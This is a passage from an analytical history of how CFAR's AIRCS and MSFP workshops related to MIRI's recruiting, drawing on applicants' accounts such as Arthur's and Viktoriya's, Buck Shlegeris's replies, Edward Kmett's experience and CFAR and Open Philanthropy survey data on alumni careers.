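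Salamon regarded all of these as mistakes, which people often made at first and then got over. AIRCS and MSFP taught participants, among other things, how to keep their basic good sense when faced with enormous stakes. Some of what participants absorbed was therefore moderating. An instructor who tells a frightened programmer that it is still fine to enjoy the beach is not trying to get as much commitment to AI safety as possible.

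Her comparison with religion also shows how such help can strengthen a belief. Someone who has just stopped believing in God may be relieved to meet contented atheists who get up in the morning and care about other people. Meeting them removes a reason to go back to church, though they offer no new argument against God's existence. A programmer who found the idea of AI catastrophe unbearable might have dropped it and gone back to work. Meeting people at Bodega Bay who believed it and were good company made it possible to keep believing it.

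This support is a benefit if the danger is real, since fear is a poor reason to ignore it, but if MIRI was wrong, it would have helped people live comfortably with a mistake. Instructors who expected newcomers to be confused for a while could also find it harder to recognize a sound objection, though Salamon's examples were mostly of people who had overreacted to the idea rather than doubted it.

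She also often treated an AIRCS workshop as a "sandbox" in which staff could try out a small temporary culture, such as one where research flourished, or where people could remain normal human beings while slowly working out how to approach alignment. She hoped that MIRI and other lasting teams would eventually have the right culture to build on. The workshops' customs, including the circles, were therefore partly a trial of how an AI safety team might live, and a guest who later joined MIRI would already have practiced living that way.

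The best reason to think that acculturation was more than the excitement of a retreat is that guests spent months away between visits. Enthusiasm fades after a few weeks at an ordinary job, and colleagues who had never heard of MIRI may have asked awkward questions, so a view that lasted until the next workshop had been tested to some extent. But few of those colleagues would have known enough about alignment to challenge the details, and the guests then returned to much the same instructors.

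Repeat visits can also make guests seem to be acculturating when they aren't. Suppose five of 15 guests take AI risk seriously and the workshop changes nobody's mind. If all five believers return but only two of the ten doubters do, five of the seven people at the next workshop are believers. If people drop out at the same rates again, believers will make up more than 90% of the third gathering. Staff who remembered only the general mood would think the workshops had gradually persuaded their guests. Salamon knew many of the guests individually, which is some protection against this mistake, but she would have seen much less of those who never came back.

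A reader at the question session raised the same problem in another form, noting that the confusions Salamon listed seemed rarer among people who worked full time at organizations concerned with the long-term future or catastrophic risk. The reader guessed that these people might have got over the confusions before they were hired, that selection might be responsible, or that it might be easier to cope when the colleagues one sees every day take the same possibility seriously. Anyone trying to explain agreement inside MIRI would have to distinguish between similar explanations.

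### How much of CFAR's work this was

Salamon estimated in 2019 that about half of CFAR's staff workshop-days (presumably one staff member working at an event for one day) over the previous year had gone into educating potential alignment researchers, mainly through AIRCS and MSFP. Mainline workshops, alumni reunions and other events unrelated to AI had taken up about 30% over the previous two years. Because the two figures cover different periods, they and the share for CFAR's other work need not total 100%.

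People in effective altruism often asked her why CFAR still ran general workshops. She answered that without them CFAR would be like a table with too few legs, which might stand for a while and then fall over. CFAR was spreading an unusual set of mental techniques, which she called a "tricky and scary thing to do," and it needed varied, articulate people to report which ones helped them and which seemed like a terrible idea. Otherwise it risked fitting its methods too closely to alignment work. The lawyer who stopped donating in 2016 had made nearly the same argument, and had thought it reasonable for CFAR to spend half its effort on AI researchers, which is roughly what it did, measured in workshop-days.

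An outsider gave a higher estimate on LessWrong in October 2021, guessing that CFAR was by then "about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI and only 40% something else." Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years, with an ambiguous period during the pandemic, but was no longer true. A reader found this hard to reconcile with other comments in which people had agreed that CFAR and MIRI were completely different organizations. The former staff member wrote their summary of CFAR's history in reply to that reader. They wrote that CFAR was mostly not a route into MIRI from 2015 to 2018, but that in the period from then to 2020, AIRCS became one of the two or three most important things CFAR did.

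The 60% figure was a stranger's guess that Salamon accepted in a brief comment without showing any calculation, so it is less reliable than a measurement. It is probably too high as a share of staff time. AIRCS and MSFP made up about half of the workshop-days in 2019, and some of their participants were preparing for work elsewhere. Scouting at mainline workshops would add some days, but not many. The guess is more plausible as a judgment of how much CFAR's work at the time was organized around MIRI's need for staff. Salamon was better placed than almost anyone to judge this, and she had no obvious reason to exaggerate it to people who were already suspicious of how close the two organizations were.

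## 2019 and 2020: applicants' accounts of being assessed at a workshop

For people who had applied for a job at MIRI, an AIRCS workshop was both a course and an interview. Arthur, the French logician who applied in 2019, described this in detail after MIRI turned him down, and Buck Shlegeris, who had handled his application, replied publicly. Even with both accounts, it is hard to tell what MIRI was judging.

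### An applicant who had doubts

Arthur discovered MIRI through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel and then his essays. He thought MIRI's research looked fun, since it seemed to involve some of the abstract mathematics that functional programmers enjoy, but he could not tell what MIRI did all day. In February 2019 Yudkowsky shared a Facebook post in which Shlegeris urged every software engineer in effective altruism to apply if they could imagine wanting to work at MIRI. Arthur had been a postdoctoral researcher who sometimes programmed, and he didn't consider himself an effective altruist, but he applied anyway and left it to MIRI to decide whether he would fit.

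He found the online quiz extremely easy. In the first of two calls, he told the interviewer that he was "not even convinced that MIRI's work is important." He recalls in *AIRCS Workshop* saying that Yudkowsky's conviction proved nothing, because MIRI raised money by convincing people that its work mattered and so had a reason to be persuasive whether or not it was right. The best argument he could find for worrying about AI was that MIRI's founders had worried about it before they could have known that anyone would pay them to.

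Arthur thought his answer had ended his application, but the interviewer did not seem to mind. The answer may have helped him, because it was roughly how CFAR taught people to reason. He had thought about incentives, acknowledged the evidence on the other side and told an awkward truth to someone who could hire him.

After the second call, MIRI invited him to AIRCS and gave him the two-day programming task. For 14 hours of work, he earned more than a French doctoral student made in seven days. He spent part of the following month reading MIRI's critics. He could see why people compared it to a cult, since it asked for money to save the world, but he found it hard to be frightened when MIRI was paying him the best wage he had ever had. The money made him more comfortable with MIRI before anyone there tried to change his mind about AI. He also reasoned that even a 1% chance that the work was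 important would make it better than most jobs open to him.

### Why at least 2%?

Arthur went to the workshop hoping to find out why people there thought the risk from AI was so high. He did not learn this in the sessions, so he asked staff in conversation. He accepted that an unaligned AI would be extremely dangerous, and that a hundred researchers should spend their careers on the problem if there was even a 2% chance of AI destroying all life within a century. He wanted to know why staff thought the chance was at least 2%.

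One person had followed recent progress in machine learning and thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people in every area, was fewer than ten breakthroughs away. Arthur had not followed the field, so this could not convince him in the same way. Another person argued that progress was so fast that AGI was inevitable. Arthur replied that a quantity can grow exponentially forever without reaching infinity. The comparison is weak, because human intelligence is finite and brains already produce it. The staff made a similar point when they told him that even if AI research stalled, people would reach AGI by simulating a brain.

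In a conversation just after the class on double crux, Arthur doubted that anybody would pay for the necessary science. He expected companies to avoid research that took decades and that competitors could copy, and universities to demand quick publications. He later concluded that he differed from most of the staff mainly because he was far more pessimistic about the future of research. By CFAR's standards it was a good conversation, though neither side changed its mind.

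The answers Arthur recorded all dealt with whether AGI would arrive. But his 2% combined the chance that AGI arrives within the century with the chance that it then destroys everyone. If he gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving, a 10% chance of disaster afterward would be enough to reach 2%. If he gave disaster a 50% chance, he would have needed to put the chance of AGI below 4% to stay under his threshold. Nobody seems to have separated the two questions for him. Doing so might have shown him that he was closer to the staff's view than he thought, or that he also disagreed with them about whether AI would be unaligned.

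Then a MIRI staff member told Arthur that his questions meant he didn't really understand the risks. He may not have, since he had only skimmed most of MIRI's writing. But a careful person also asks for the reasons behind a probability before accepting it, and the remark could have led other staff to see Arthur's doubt as ignorance.

### Speaking openly to a possible employer

Several exercises worked best if guests were frank. In the circles, Arthur understood that he was supposed to be as honest as possible about his feelings, while people in the same house were considering him for an internship. In the rationality classes, guests were asked to work on a personal problem. Arthur's biggest problem was that he needed a salary, and the instructor helping him with it might later give an opinion on whether to hire him. On the last day, he filled in a feedback form about the workshop, which was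 partly his job interview, before he knew the result.

Arthur called all this extremely awkward and said it made the workshop hard to enjoy. He didn't think the staff were deceiving anyone, and he believed nobody was taking notes on him. Someone from MIRI advised him to treat the workshop as a place to meet people, not as an interview. He replied in his post that it could be an interview whether or not the staff thought of it as one.

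During a trip to the beach, Arthur finally raised the problem with Shlegeris, who agreed that activities such as circling could be difficult for an applicant but said he could do nothing about it. Arthur suggested warning applicants in advance. He also said that knowing the decision would solve his problem, then quickly added that he was not asking for it. He later admitted that this was untrue. He was fairly sure MIRI would reject him and would have liked to know, but he thought asking would hurt his chances.

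Arthur held back at least twice more. Shlegeris gave a talk comparing the computing done by all the brains in the history of evolution with the power of present and future supercomputers. By this reckoning a supercomputer should already be able to simulate a human, yet nobody had come close. Shlegeris asked the guests what was wrong with the argument. Arthur offered the modest objection that one would also have to simulate the creatures' surroundings. He actually thought the whole approach made no sense, because programs don't work by default and somebody has to make a precise effort to build them. It reminded him of students who asked why their program failed when he could not see why they had expected it to work. He kept this to himself because it was hard to put into words, and he added that saying it "probably would not have helped my recruitment either."

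He also never asked why MIRI wanted to hire developers or what he would do there, although he had come partly to find out. He felt by then that it would be in bad taste to remind people that he wanted a job.

So the assessment gave MIRI a less accurate picture of the applicant. Shlegeris had invited criticism of his talk but did not hear Arthur's best criticism. An applicant who is less stubborn than Arthur, or has less money, might also express more agreement than he feels. By the end of the workshop, staff could mistake his politeness for a change of mind.

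A LessWrong commenter named Ben thought the strain had affected Arthur more than most people at such events. In Ben's view, they usually had a very good time and managed to ignore it. Ben had often felt it himself at rationalist and effective altruist gatherings, where guests try to forget that a pleasant conversation may decide whether somebody hires them. Salamon told Arthur that his complaints made sense to her and that CFAR kept making small adjustments in response to feedback, though slowly.

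### Shlegeris's reply

Shlegeris let Arthur review his reply before posting it. He called Arthur "a really smart, good programmer" with less background in AI safety than many of the people he considered. He had thought bringing Arthur to AIRCS was worth the effort because it would be "really cool if it worked out."

Arthur had wondered why MIRI invited him before seeing his programming task, since the trip would be wasted if he failed. Shlegeris answered that he had thought Arthur very likely to do well, and that Arthur did. The pay rate that impressed Arthur was less than a Bay Area contractor would charge.

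Arthur had suspected that MIRI might have decided against him before the workshop, though he thought this unlikely because Shlegeris would have had to lie so consistently. Shlegeris confirmed that the workshop had made the difference to whether MIRI wanted to make Arthur an offer then. Shlegeris's best guess beforehand was that Arthur would not be a good fit immediately, "because of his insufficient background in AI safety." At the workshop, Shlegeris came to feel that this guess was right and that the gamble had not paid off. He had told Arthur, truthfully, that he hoped they would keep in contact.

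He agreed that the mixture of workshop and interview was awkward and wished he knew how to do it better. He tried to be as open with applicants as he could, and believed he was more open than most. He thought he did warn them about the awkwardness and was surprised that it had surprised Arthur. He could not have given an answer at the beach because he needed to talk to his coworkers first. He also thought being asked to be as honest as possible was a poor description of circling.

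Arthur conceded that he might have forgotten the warning, but he did not recall hearing Shlegeris's doubts about his background. Hearing them would have helped him. A newcomer to the subject would expect to be a poor fit at most companies, but MIRI seemed so unusual to Arthur that he had thought it might want developers who would enjoy working with rationalists and could learn the rest later. He suggested that Shlegeris may have seemed more open to himself than to the applicant. Arthur admitted that he had not been completely open either.

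The two mostly agree about what happened. Where they differ over what someone said, Arthur's memory is less certain. He reported that a researcher who had given a talk about trying to simulate a worm's nervous system was glad that nobody had succeeded. The researcher denied this, and Arthur replied that he was becoming alarmed by how much he had got wrong in four days. His account of his own discomfort and of what he chose not to say does not have this problem.

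### Belief, knowledge or fit

Arthur guessed that MIRI had rejected him because he joined in the discussions less than other guests and kept saying he was not convinced. He was puzzled, though, because Shlegeris had known about his doubts since the first call. Shlegeris said the problem was that Arthur lacked background.

A refusal on either ground would look the same from outside, because Arthur was both sceptical and new to the subject.

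| Candidate | If MIRI hired for belief | If MIRI hired for knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the arguments and accepts them | Possible hire | Possible hire |
| Knows the arguments and doubts them | Rejection | Possible hire |
| Accepts the danger but knows little | Possible hire | Rejection |
| Doubts the danger and knows little | Rejection | Rejection |

Only cases in the two middle rows could settle the matter. MIRI would have had to consider either an able programmer who had read everything and remained a sceptic or a keen believer who had read almost nothing. MIRI's staff may remember such people, but Arthur's case shows outsiders only what happened in the bottom row.

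Shlegeris's explanation has the advantage of being consistent with the invitation, since an organization that simply refused to employ doubters could have declined to fly Arthur out. He also praised Arthur's intelligence and programming when he gave it. But Arthur could not acquire years of background in four days, so Shlegeris must have hoped for something else from Bodega Bay. Perhaps Arthur would learn very fast, or offer ideas that made his lack of reading unimportant. Arthur might also have become convinced, and staff would have found this hard to distinguish from quick learning, since people who find an argument compelling tend to talk about it fluently and want to hear more.

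Fit is a third possible explanation, and it overlaps with the other two. In November 2019 Shlegeris said he now thought MIRI should be pickier about technical ability than he had first believed, and should also select for "culture fit," meaning the ability to do well where researchers largely directed themselves. MIRI had few managers, and its engineers had to decide for themselves much of what to work on. He did not require knowledge of particular tools, and MIRI had hired people who knew no Haskell.

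An engineer who cannot see why the work matters is at a disadvantage in such a workplace, because nobody else will choose the next task. This gives MIRI a legitimate reason to care whether applicants understand its view, but a weaker reason to care whether they agree with it. A well-read sceptic could probably have worked out what that view implied about the next experiment. Staff might still have preferred a believer, who would be less likely to leave and more pleasant to work with, and they could have called this "fit" without ever deciding to select for belief.

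Ben, the commenter, thought the process was healthy for this reason. He cared mostly about how potential colleagues thought and rarely about whether they used phrases such as "AI safety." He thought spending several days together before judging was a better way to find interesting colleagues than taking everyone who passed a coding test and then persuading them that the research was important. The process he defended selected people for how they reasoned and left agreement about risk for later.

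### A believer who did not get a call

Viktoriya, a programmer then living in Russia, applied to MIRI as a software engineer on February 26, 2020. She describes what followed in *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here’s what happened next* (2022). She took the online quiz on March 2. A week later Triplebyte, the company that ran it, wrote that she had done particularly well and offered to speed up her applications to other companies. The same day, Shlegeris rejected her but listed tasks that might impress him enough to reconsider, each of which looked like about a week's work.

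She wanted to leave Russia, which was fighting in Ukraine and Syria, and she believed a deadline for American work visas was close. She could have spent the week applying elsewhere, but she did not want to join companies that were not working on alignment. She finished one of the tasks and reminded Shlegeris of the deadline, but got no answer before it passed. Two months later he wrote that the pandemic had disrupted hiring and that he had put her on a list of people to contact when it resumed, but she never heard that hiring had resumed.

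When Viktoriya posted on LessWrong in 2021, Shlegeris gave her general advice about finding a job in AI safety. She found work in Germany, later won the American visa lottery, and joined a training program for alignment researchers.

Viktoriya mentions no workshop, so her case is most useful for comparison with Arthur's. He told MIRI that he doubted its work mattered and received two calls, a paid task and a flight to California. She had given up other opportunities in order to work on alignment and received none of these. At the early stages, then, believing in MIRI's cause did not reliably give applicants an advantage. Two cases a year apart are weak evidence, and the pandemic began between her quiz and the lost correspondence, but they count against the idea that MIRI screened applicants for belief from the start.

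Viktoriya's theory was that MIRI no longer needed programmers by early 2020, wanted people with new research ideas, and found the pandemic a convenient excuse. A former MIRI staff member replied that MIRI tracked its applications but nobody checked whether people were being forgotten, and applicants it did not know how to evaluate could wait a long time or never get an answer. The hard part, this person said, was deciding whether to reject someone. Staff had to weigh whether the candidate suited the part of MIRI they most wanted to expand next against whether they might want that person in a year. This account doesn't disprove Viktoriya's theory, but it suggests that a borderline candidate's prospects depended partly on MIRI's needs at the time.

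### Kmett's terms

Edward Kmett, the Haskell developer whom Arthur met at the workshop, wrote the closest thing to an account by somebody MIRI had hired. MIRI (2018) had announced in November 2018 that he was joining, and that Jaan Tallinn, a longtime donor, was providing the initial funding. Kmett would spend part of his time helping the research team grow and the rest on his own project, a programming language and tools for writing very complex programs with known desirable properties. MIRI admired this work but did not consider it part of its main research. It hoped that Kmett and his colleagues would adopt some of each other's ways of solving problems and "converge on research directions over time."

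MIRI therefore hired Kmett without requiring agreement about what to work on, and expected some agreement to develop on both sides. After about 16 months at MIRI, he wrote that he had been "internalizing MIRI's goals" and looking for obstacles he could remove in nearby areas of research. He called MIRI's work "their" work, then corrected himself to "our."

He still did peripheral work. He compared his aims and MIRI's to two different directions in geometry, and looked for work in which his own efforts would move the world furthest in MIRI's direction. Some of his projects also needed comments from outsiders, which he could not get under MIRI's secrecy. At other times he helped with an internal project close to his experience, or suggested another way of looking at a problem.

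Soares had given Kmett great freedom in choosing what to do, and Kmett joked that Soares could not have found "a more effective way to leash me to his cause had he tried." A workplace can change someone this way without anyone arguing with him. A person who is free to pick his own problems and likes his colleagues will start to pick problems that help them, and after a year he may think of their goals as his own.

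Kmett does not say what he believed about AI risk before he joined MIRI, so he may already have agreed with it to some extent. His attendance at many workshops doesn't resolve this, because he went partly as a representative of MIRI who was learning how to explain it. He later left to become head of software at Groq, an AI hardware company, where he wanted to make the hardware more useful for "the kinds of things I think we can actually reason about." He had been interested in systems that people can understand before he joined MIRI, and he remained interested after he left.

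Kmett was also an exceptional recruit, and MIRI used the announcement of his hiring to advertise for more engineers. An unknown graduate would have been less able to arrange a job around a separate project. Kmett had greatly enjoyed meeting Arthur, whose knowledge of logic and automata theory was exactly what he needed at the time, and was sorry that Arthur was not hired. Arthur would have loved to work with him, but shared interests were evidently not enough to get an ordinary applicant hired, and Kmett already had an assistant.

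### Who writes these accounts

Arthur's account, with Shlegeris's confirmation, shows that MIRI could invite an open sceptic and that a workshop could decide an application. It doesn't show whether MIRI usually treated sceptics this way, because Arthur was only one guest and AIRCS had room for around 270 over its whole run.

A reader named Mark, who had attended the earlier "CFAR for ML" workshop, told Arthur that he had also gone home confused and that the confusion was not Arthur's fault. Mark recognized much of what Arthur described, thought he had understood the arguments rather well, and believed MIRI was worse off for turning him away. Stories about MIRI's powers of persuasion usually leave out people like these two, who spent days with its arguments and remained unconvinced. Mark's agreement is not independent evidence of how common such people were, since readers who share an author's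 confusion are more likely to comment.

Rejected applicants have more to explain than other guests, and less to lose by writing about it. Arthur said he had written the post he would have liked to read before applying, and meant it to be positive on the whole. To limit the effect of MIRI's decision on the post, he tried to write as much as he could before hearing back, but the rejection came before he had finished, and he knew it had probably affected what he wrote. Viktoriya wrote because MIRI had asked how it could improve its hiring and her quieter complaints had achieved little. She noticed that most of the personal stories she could find about MIRI were negative, suspected that unhappy people were more likely to write, and asked others to share their stories.

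People whom MIRI hired had reasons not to write about how they were recruited. They could not discuss much of their research, and a frank account of what persuaded them to join might embarrass them or their colleagues. Guests who enjoyed four days by the sea and returned to their old jobs had little reason to write about it either. If an employee did write, their colleagues' views would also influence how they remembered the experience. Arthur, who did not get the internship, said he would probably have been "more MIRI aligned" if he had.

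## 2015 to 2020: who was hired, and what surveys of participants show

MIRI and CFAR also published figures on hiring, which cover people who never wrote about how they were recruited. CFAR produced most of these figures while fundraising, and it wanted to know how much good its programs did, not whether they made people agree with MIRI.

### Named hires

MIRI seldom said which program, if any, had led someone to a job there. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists five new research staff (Sam Eisenstat, Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton), but the list does not include where MIRI found them. MIRI also ran trials for software engineers in summer 2017, which led to one hire.

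CFAR (2017) wrote in *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* that most of MIRI's staff had attended a workshop, and that many gave CFAR some credit for leading them to MIRI or making them more effective. It described five researchers, three of whom guessed what would have happened without CFAR.

| Researcher | Program | Situation beforehand | Guess about what would have happened otherwise |
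|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick LaVictoire | Workshop in 2012 | Knew people around MIRI, unsure about an academic career | 30% chance of working at MIRI, instead of 60% |
| Benya Fallenstein | Workshop in July 2013 | Had done research with MIRI, which had discussed a job | None reported |
| Jessica Taylor | Workshop in January 2015 | Belonged to the local rationality community, planned to work at Google | 10% to 50% chance of never joining |
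| Scott Garrabrant | MSFP in 2015 | Had made progress on MIRI's problems | Probably joining half a year later |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | MSFP in 2015 | Interested in AI safety, expected to need years more study | None reported |

All five already had some connection to MIRI or an interest in AI safety. The programs mostly changed what they did about it. Fallenstein had been very reluctant to leave a PhD program, and worked out with a CFAR staff member which drawbacks of leaving could be fixed. Garrabrant was choosing between MIRI and a postdoctoral job in mathematics. He said the program put him among people "who got me excited about the MIRI option," and he then finished his PhD in five months. None of the five describes coming to believe that AI was dangerous.

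LaVictoire's guess implies that of 100 people in his position, 60 would have joined with CFAR's influence and 30 without it, which gives CFAR about half the credit for his joining. Adding Taylor's range brings the total for the two of them to between 0.6 and one extra hire. LaVictoire warned that he did not expect to be good at such estimates. Still, one researcher mattered a great deal to MIRI, which then had six research fellows. Soares told CFAR that if one of them had not joined, MIRI would most likely have had a smaller team rather than a different researcher.

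Adding up such credits would count some people more than once, as Soares's own case shows. MIRI hired him in 2014, after one of its research workshops, because Fallenstein had asked after him. He thought he would otherwise have taken at least two more years to get involved. But Yudkowsky's essays had started the change in his views. The essays, MIRI's workshop, Fallenstein and CFAR (which had helped Fallenstein join) could therefore each rightly be credited with bringing in the same executive director, since he might not have arrived when he did if any one of them had been missing.

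### The "sizable number"

In 2019 Salamon wrote that AIRCS and MSFP had helped educate "a sizable number" of MIRI's hires over the previous two years. A reader quoted an unfinished sentence that seems to come from an early version of her answer. In it she wrote "N" in place of the number and said she was sure that some, but not all, of the hires would have happened without the programs.

She referred readers to CFAR's progress report for details. In it, CFAR (2019) reported that MIRI had hired six AIRCS graduates and that more were in the pipeline, but gave no figure for MSFP. Six was a large number for MIRI, which earlier that year had expected to add only six to eight research staff by the end of 2019. By then AIRCS had offered about 250 places, so MIRI hired about one person for every 40 places. The rate per guest was somewhat higher, since some people attended more than once.

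CFAR also counted 12 AIRCS graduates who had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and judged that the workshops had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine cases. If the six people at MIRI were among the 12, as seems likely, the workshops mattered for at least three of them, because CFAR doubted the workshops' influence in only three of the 12 cases. Three of the 12 graduates had since left, two from internships and one from a full-time job.

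Four months earlier, CFAR had reported that eight AIRCS alumni had found new full-time jobs in AI safety, and that roughly half said the workshops had played a substantial role. The later share, three quarters, may be higher only because that count included internships and CFAR's staff judged the workshops' role themselves, using a lower standard than "substantial."

CFAR's widest count covered 66 technical researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended some kind of workshop. Some may have attended only after being hired, since the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* records a November 2017 workshop for people who were already MIRI researchers. CFAR thought workshops had helped bring about at least 15 of the 66 careers.

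| People counted | Published | Out of | Influence claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 alumni who had worked at or with MIRI | December 2017 | 894 alumni | A significant role for CFAR in all 15 cases |
| 8 AIRCS alumni in full-time safety jobs | August 2019 | Total not given | A substantial role in roughly half |
| 6 AIRCS alumni hired by MIRI | December 2019 | About 250 places | Not stated for these six |
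| 12 AIRCS alumni in safety jobs or internships | December 2019 | About 250 places | A non-trivial role in 9 |
| 38 researchers who had attended any workshop | December 2019 | 66 researchers | A non-trivial role in at least 15 |

CFAR acknowledged the weakness of these claims, writing that neither its staff nor participants had much ability to predict what would have happened if they had never met. The effect of an AIRCS workshop is especially hard to judge for guests who had already applied to MIRI, because MIRI might have hired them after an ordinary interview.

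### Alumni who went elsewhere

AIRCS graduates also took jobs at the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI's alignment team and Ought, a nonprofit research group. If the 12 include MIRI's six, the other six worked for organizations that had their own ideas about how to make AI safe. The workshops may have been better at bringing people into AI safety than at persuading them of MIRI's view of the technical problem. But some of those who worked elsewhere may have shared that view and failed to get a job at MIRI, or wanted to live somewhere other than Berkeley.

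Victoria Krakovna is the clearest example in CFAR's case studies of someone who became more worried about AI after a workshop. She had not thought much about AI safety before attending an early workshop in summer 2011. That autumn she moved to Boston for a PhD and got back in touch with people she had met at the workshop. Conversations in the local rationality community helped persuade her to take the danger more seriously. She later helped found the Future of Life Institute, met DeepMind's leaders at its 2015 conference, and eventually joined DeepMind's safety team.

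The workshop influenced Krakovna's views mostly by introducing her to people who influenced them over the following years. She guessed that she would have been less likely to work on AI safety without that community. A survey on the last day of the workshop would probably have missed this effect, and a count of MIRI's hires would have missed her because she ended up at DeepMind.

Two other alumni already thought existential risk was worth some of their money, and CFAR helped persuade them to make it their career. Eric Rogstad thought that without CFAR he would have been an ordinary programmer, giving 10% of his income to a mix of MIRI and charities recommended by GiveWell. Stephanie Zolayvar was an engineer at Google who gave mainly to global poverty charities and also to groups working on existential risk. After meeting people at CFAR events who worked on such problems full time, she began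 to think she could too. Both joined Arbital, an online discussion platform that grew out of an idea of Yudkowsky's.

Even alumni found it hard to separate CFAR's influence from that of the people around it. Ben Hoffman, who attended several programs and later wrote about AI risk, called the two together the "CFARbundle." He attributed about 20% of the changes in his thinking directly to CFAR and another 40% to the wider rationality community, which he noted CFAR had also influenced.

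### Before and after a workshop

None of the participant surveys reported people's beliefs about AI both before and after a program. CFAR compared people before and after its mainline workshops, but it asked about other things.

CFAR's best-designed study was a randomized trial in the summer of 2012. CFAR admitted some applicants at random and surveyed both those who attended and those who did not, before the workshops and about a year later. It found improvements in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could deal with problems. The sample was small and CFAR had measured many outcomes, so some improvements could have appeared by chance.

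Before the 2012 workshops, CFAR also interviewed participants about intellectual topics and scored their reasoning. The scores were unreliable and the interviews took a lot of work, so CFAR never repeated the interviews afterward. It also did not publish the trial's results promptly. Years later, a reader who had been in the comparison group complained about the delay and said it reduced their trust in CFAR's newer research. CFAR replied that the study had been too small to be very informative, but that withholding the results had been a mistake.

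If that trial had included a question about AI risk, it would have directly tested whether the workshop persuaded people. Attendance was assigned at random, so the two groups should have started with similar views on average, and a large difference a year later would probably have been due to the workshop. The trial was small and could easily have missed a modest effect, but no later study offered as good an opportunity to test this.

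CFAR's larger study had no control group. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Dan Keys followed people who attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. About a week before their workshop, 196 people filled in a survey, and 135 of them answered again about a year later. He measured change in standard deviations. A change of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd.

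| Outcome | Change in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Openness to ideas | 0.06 | No |
| Useful conversations about one's own thinking | 0.02 | No |

Participants reported happier and better organized lives, which is what many of them had come for. The evidence that they reasoned better was much weaker. Keys tested for four common errors, but could not detect three of them in the first place. The fourth test was a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is not, and if she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is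 looking at her. Before the workshop, 34% of participants got it right, compared with 43% of a different group of participants afterward, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

With no control group, Keys considered whether people had improved simply because a year had passed, but those who answered after a shorter gap had improved about as much as those who answered after a longer one. People who never answered might have benefited less, but he estimated from the pattern of late replies that including them would have reduced the overall effect only from 0.54 to 0.51. It's harder to rule out that people gave answers they had learned to think desirable. CFAR taught people that planning for obstacles was a good idea, so Keys advised readers to put less trust in the improvement in planning.

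None of the outcomes he measured concerned AI. He wrote that the study did not focus on how well participants formed beliefs or how they affected the world. His results therefore can't show whether workshops made people more worried about AI. They do suggest that attending a workshop could change someone's life in ways unrelated to MIRI.

### Counting useful alumni

In May 2016, about seven months before it adopted AI safety as its focus, CFAR began trying to measure more systematically how much its alumni were helping the world. Its *2017 Impact Report* (CFAR 2017) describes surveys that CFAR sent to all alumni in 2016 and 2017. Staff read the answers and counted people as having an "increase in expected impact" if they were doing or preparing for valuable work, this was much better than their earlier path, and CFAR had played a significant part in the change.

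By this standard, 159 of 894 alumni had increased their impact. Fifteen had worked at or with MIRI. Another 28 had taken concrete steps toward a technical career in AI safety but did not yet have a job in it, and 32 counted mainly because of donations. About half the alumni had not answered the survey. Staff also counted about a quarter of respondents as having no increase, because these respondents gave too little information to tell.

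Of the participants CFAR knew to have been involved in effective altruism or the rationality community before attending, 32% had increased their impact, compared with 14% of the others. This is the strongest evidence of selection, because some of the people already involved may have been likely to change careers anyway. But some newcomers also increased their impact, so the workshops were useful to them too.

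CFAR then interviewed some of its most influential alumni and wrote profiles of 22, including 12 for their work on AI safety. All 12 had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and for eight it had already been a major focus. So at most four could have gone from slight interest to serious commitment after arriving. CFAR may still have helped persuade those four that the danger was real, since they could have known about it without believing in it. It might also have persuaded some of the eight that MIRI was right about the technical problem, but the profiles did not measure that.

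CFAR's staff had also recognized most of the 22 as especially promising when they first arrived. As with scouting at mainline workshops, this could reflect good judgment or the extra attention such guests received. CFAR had no comparison group of promising guests whom it had ignored.

The interviewers tried to stop alumni from crediting CFAR out of politeness by asking what a "counterfactual you" who had never met CFAR would be doing. Most people like to think they would have done something worthwhile anyway, so the question gave alumni a reason to play down CFAR's role. CFAR dropped five of the 29 people it had approached because it seemed to have made little difference to them. That was reasonable for a study of how CFAR helped people, but it means the 22 profiles can't show how often it helped.

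Several alumni said CFAR had made it easier to take existential risk seriously without feeling overwhelmed, or to separate what they thought about AI from their career worries and from how people around them talked about it. This was the closest that alumni came to describing a change in outlook in the interviews. Their answers suggest that the workshops made some people more willing to think about a frightening idea, though those people could still reach opposite conclusions about it.

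CFAR also estimated that participants in its special AI programs had gained about 3.3 times as much expected impact as those at mainline workshops. Many people had attended more than one program, so CFAR calculated the ratio in two ways and averaged the results. The ratio was 3.7 when every program a person attended got full credit for them, and 2.9 when the first program got all the credit.

Neither method accounts for the largest difficulty, which is that people who came to an AI program already wanted to work on AI. CFAR thought AI work was especially valuable, so anyone who went on to do it scored highly. Someone who studied the arguments carefully and concluded that AI was safe would not have counted as a success unless they also found other work CFAR thought valuable. CFAR acknowledged that it might undervalue alumni whose worldview differed from its own, and that its method would tend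 to miss people who did less good because of its influence.

### Open Philanthropy's survey

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy ran a more independent survey to learn what had led people into work it considered important for the long-term future, including work on AI and biosecurity. It invited 242 people whose careers it or its advisers thought especially valuable, and 217 answered. Respondents received $200 for a survey that took two or three hours. The survey was not fully independent of the programs, since leaders of MIRI and CFAR were among those who advised on its design. CFAR later used the survey for its own research, but Open Philanthropy kept those responses out of its results.

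Respondents described their lives, chose the things that had most increased their expected good effect on the world, and rated how much each of 34 organizations, authors and meeting places had helped or hindered them, from hindered a lot to helped a lot. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* placed Yudkowsky's writing among the influences that did best on several measures. It placed CFAR in a "second tier" with OpenAI and LessWrong, which did as well as the leaders on some measures and worse on others. The summary put MIRI in neither group.

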